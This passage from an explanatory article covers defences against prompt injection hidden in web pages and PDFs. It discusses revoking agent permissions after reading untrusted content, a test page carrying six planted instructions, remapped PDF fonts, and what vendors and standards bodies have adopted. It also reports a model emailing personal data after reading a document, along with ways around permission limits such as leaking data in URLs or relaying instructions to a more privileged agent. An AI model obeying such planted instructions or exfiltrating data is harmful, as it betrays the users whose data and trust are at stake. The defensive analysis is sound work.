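Software can remove an agent's permission to send email, run programs or change files once the agent has read an untrusted page. A hidden instruction then can't use those permissions, even if the model tries to obey it. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, this rule would have stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from emailing personal data after it read the document, however the attacker worded the request.

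*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home system that works this way. As a test, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. The extractor dropped the two in an HTML comment and an image description, but the other four reached the models as ordinary page text. The models ignored the instructions and answered the question about bins correctly on all three routes Saxton tried.

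Saxton doesn't rely on models to do this every time. Only one part of the system may read web pages, and it has read-only tools. If any other part does read a page, a small program blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of that task. The program runs outside the model before every tool call, so instructions on the page can't override it.

The rule also blocks legitimate work. An agent couldn't read an invoice and then email it to the accounts department unless a person or a separate program approved the message. Attackers can also get around the rule. A read-only tool that opens web addresses can leak data if the agent puts the data in the address. If the agent's summary repeats a planted instruction, a second agent with more permissions could act on it.

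Limiting an agent's permissions also doesn't prevent false answers. One of Saxton's six instructions told the model to say that a £52 subscription was free, which it could have done in its reply without using any tools. An agent with no permissions at all would still misreport the state in the Maryland contract.

### Admitting what the model has not seen

For answers, the remaining safeguard is for the assistant to say how it read the page and, as LayerX recommends, not to call a page safe if it can't render it. The reading pipeline should supply this notice, because it has a record of whether the model received an image, and the model may lack that information. The notice should appear only when it matters, since people soon ignore a warning that comes with every answer. In Gemini's web chat, it would have been most useful when a document became too long for the protection that shorter ones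 received. The same applies to the Claude app, which reads PDFs of more than 100 pages as text only.

A user can see which part of the answer to check from a notice that the model read only stored text, though the notice doesn't correct the answer. A lawyer who sees it can look at the page for the state, the price and the names of the parties.

### What companies and standards bodies have adopted

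By late 2026, AI companies had partly adopted these measures. OpenAI and Anthropic document that their APIs give models both an image of each PDF page and the extracted text. Gemini's web chat appeared to rely on images for shorter files when Liu and Ming tested it. None of these systems implements the full measure, in which the model never receives the stored text of any page.

Some services, including OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, also appear to filter some hidden text, but this doesn't affect remapped letters. LayerX credits only Microsoft with fully fixing the problem it reported, and doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. Liu and Ming reported their PDF findings to all seven vendors they tested and were still in contact with them at publication.

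Anyone can set up limits on permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code has documented *hooks*, which let a user's own program block a tool call, and Saxton's system uses them. Saxton wrote the rule about web pages, so the system is not evidence that Anthropic applies that rule by default.

PDF/A-2u requires correct mappings, and the PDF Association's examples, still marked as a beta release in November 2025, count a false mapping as a failure. Standards bodies have stated this rule more clearly than they have enforced it. Liu and Ming argue for either tighter wording in the main PDF standard or a check when a document enters a model's pipeline. The check would allow legitimate differences between the displayed and extracted text and block the rest.

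There is little evidence either way about browsers. Neither LayerX nor Liu and Ming report a browser that replaces remapped fonts or warns about them, but they did not look for one.
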